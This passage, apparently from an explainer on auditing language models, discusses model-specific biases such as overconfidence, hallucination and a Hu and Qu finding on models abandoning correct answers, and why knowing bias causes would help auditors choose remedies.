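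Auditors also have good reason to look for errors that people don't make. Stella and colleagues call for research beyond human biases. In the University of Trento's *Interview with Massimo Stella*, Stella says that language models have a completely different architecture from ours, and gives overconfidence and hallucination (making things up) as examples of their characteristic biases. Hu and Qu found a stranger bias, which an auditor using only tests from a psychology textbook would probably never have checked for. Their models dropped about a quarter of their correct answers after reading six lines that agreed with those answers.

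Knowing the cause would still help an auditor. If models anchored for the same reason as people, the auditor could use decades of research on people to decide which remedies to try and where else to expect errors. Without knowing the cause, the school has to test each remedy on the model itself, and again when the developer releases a new version.
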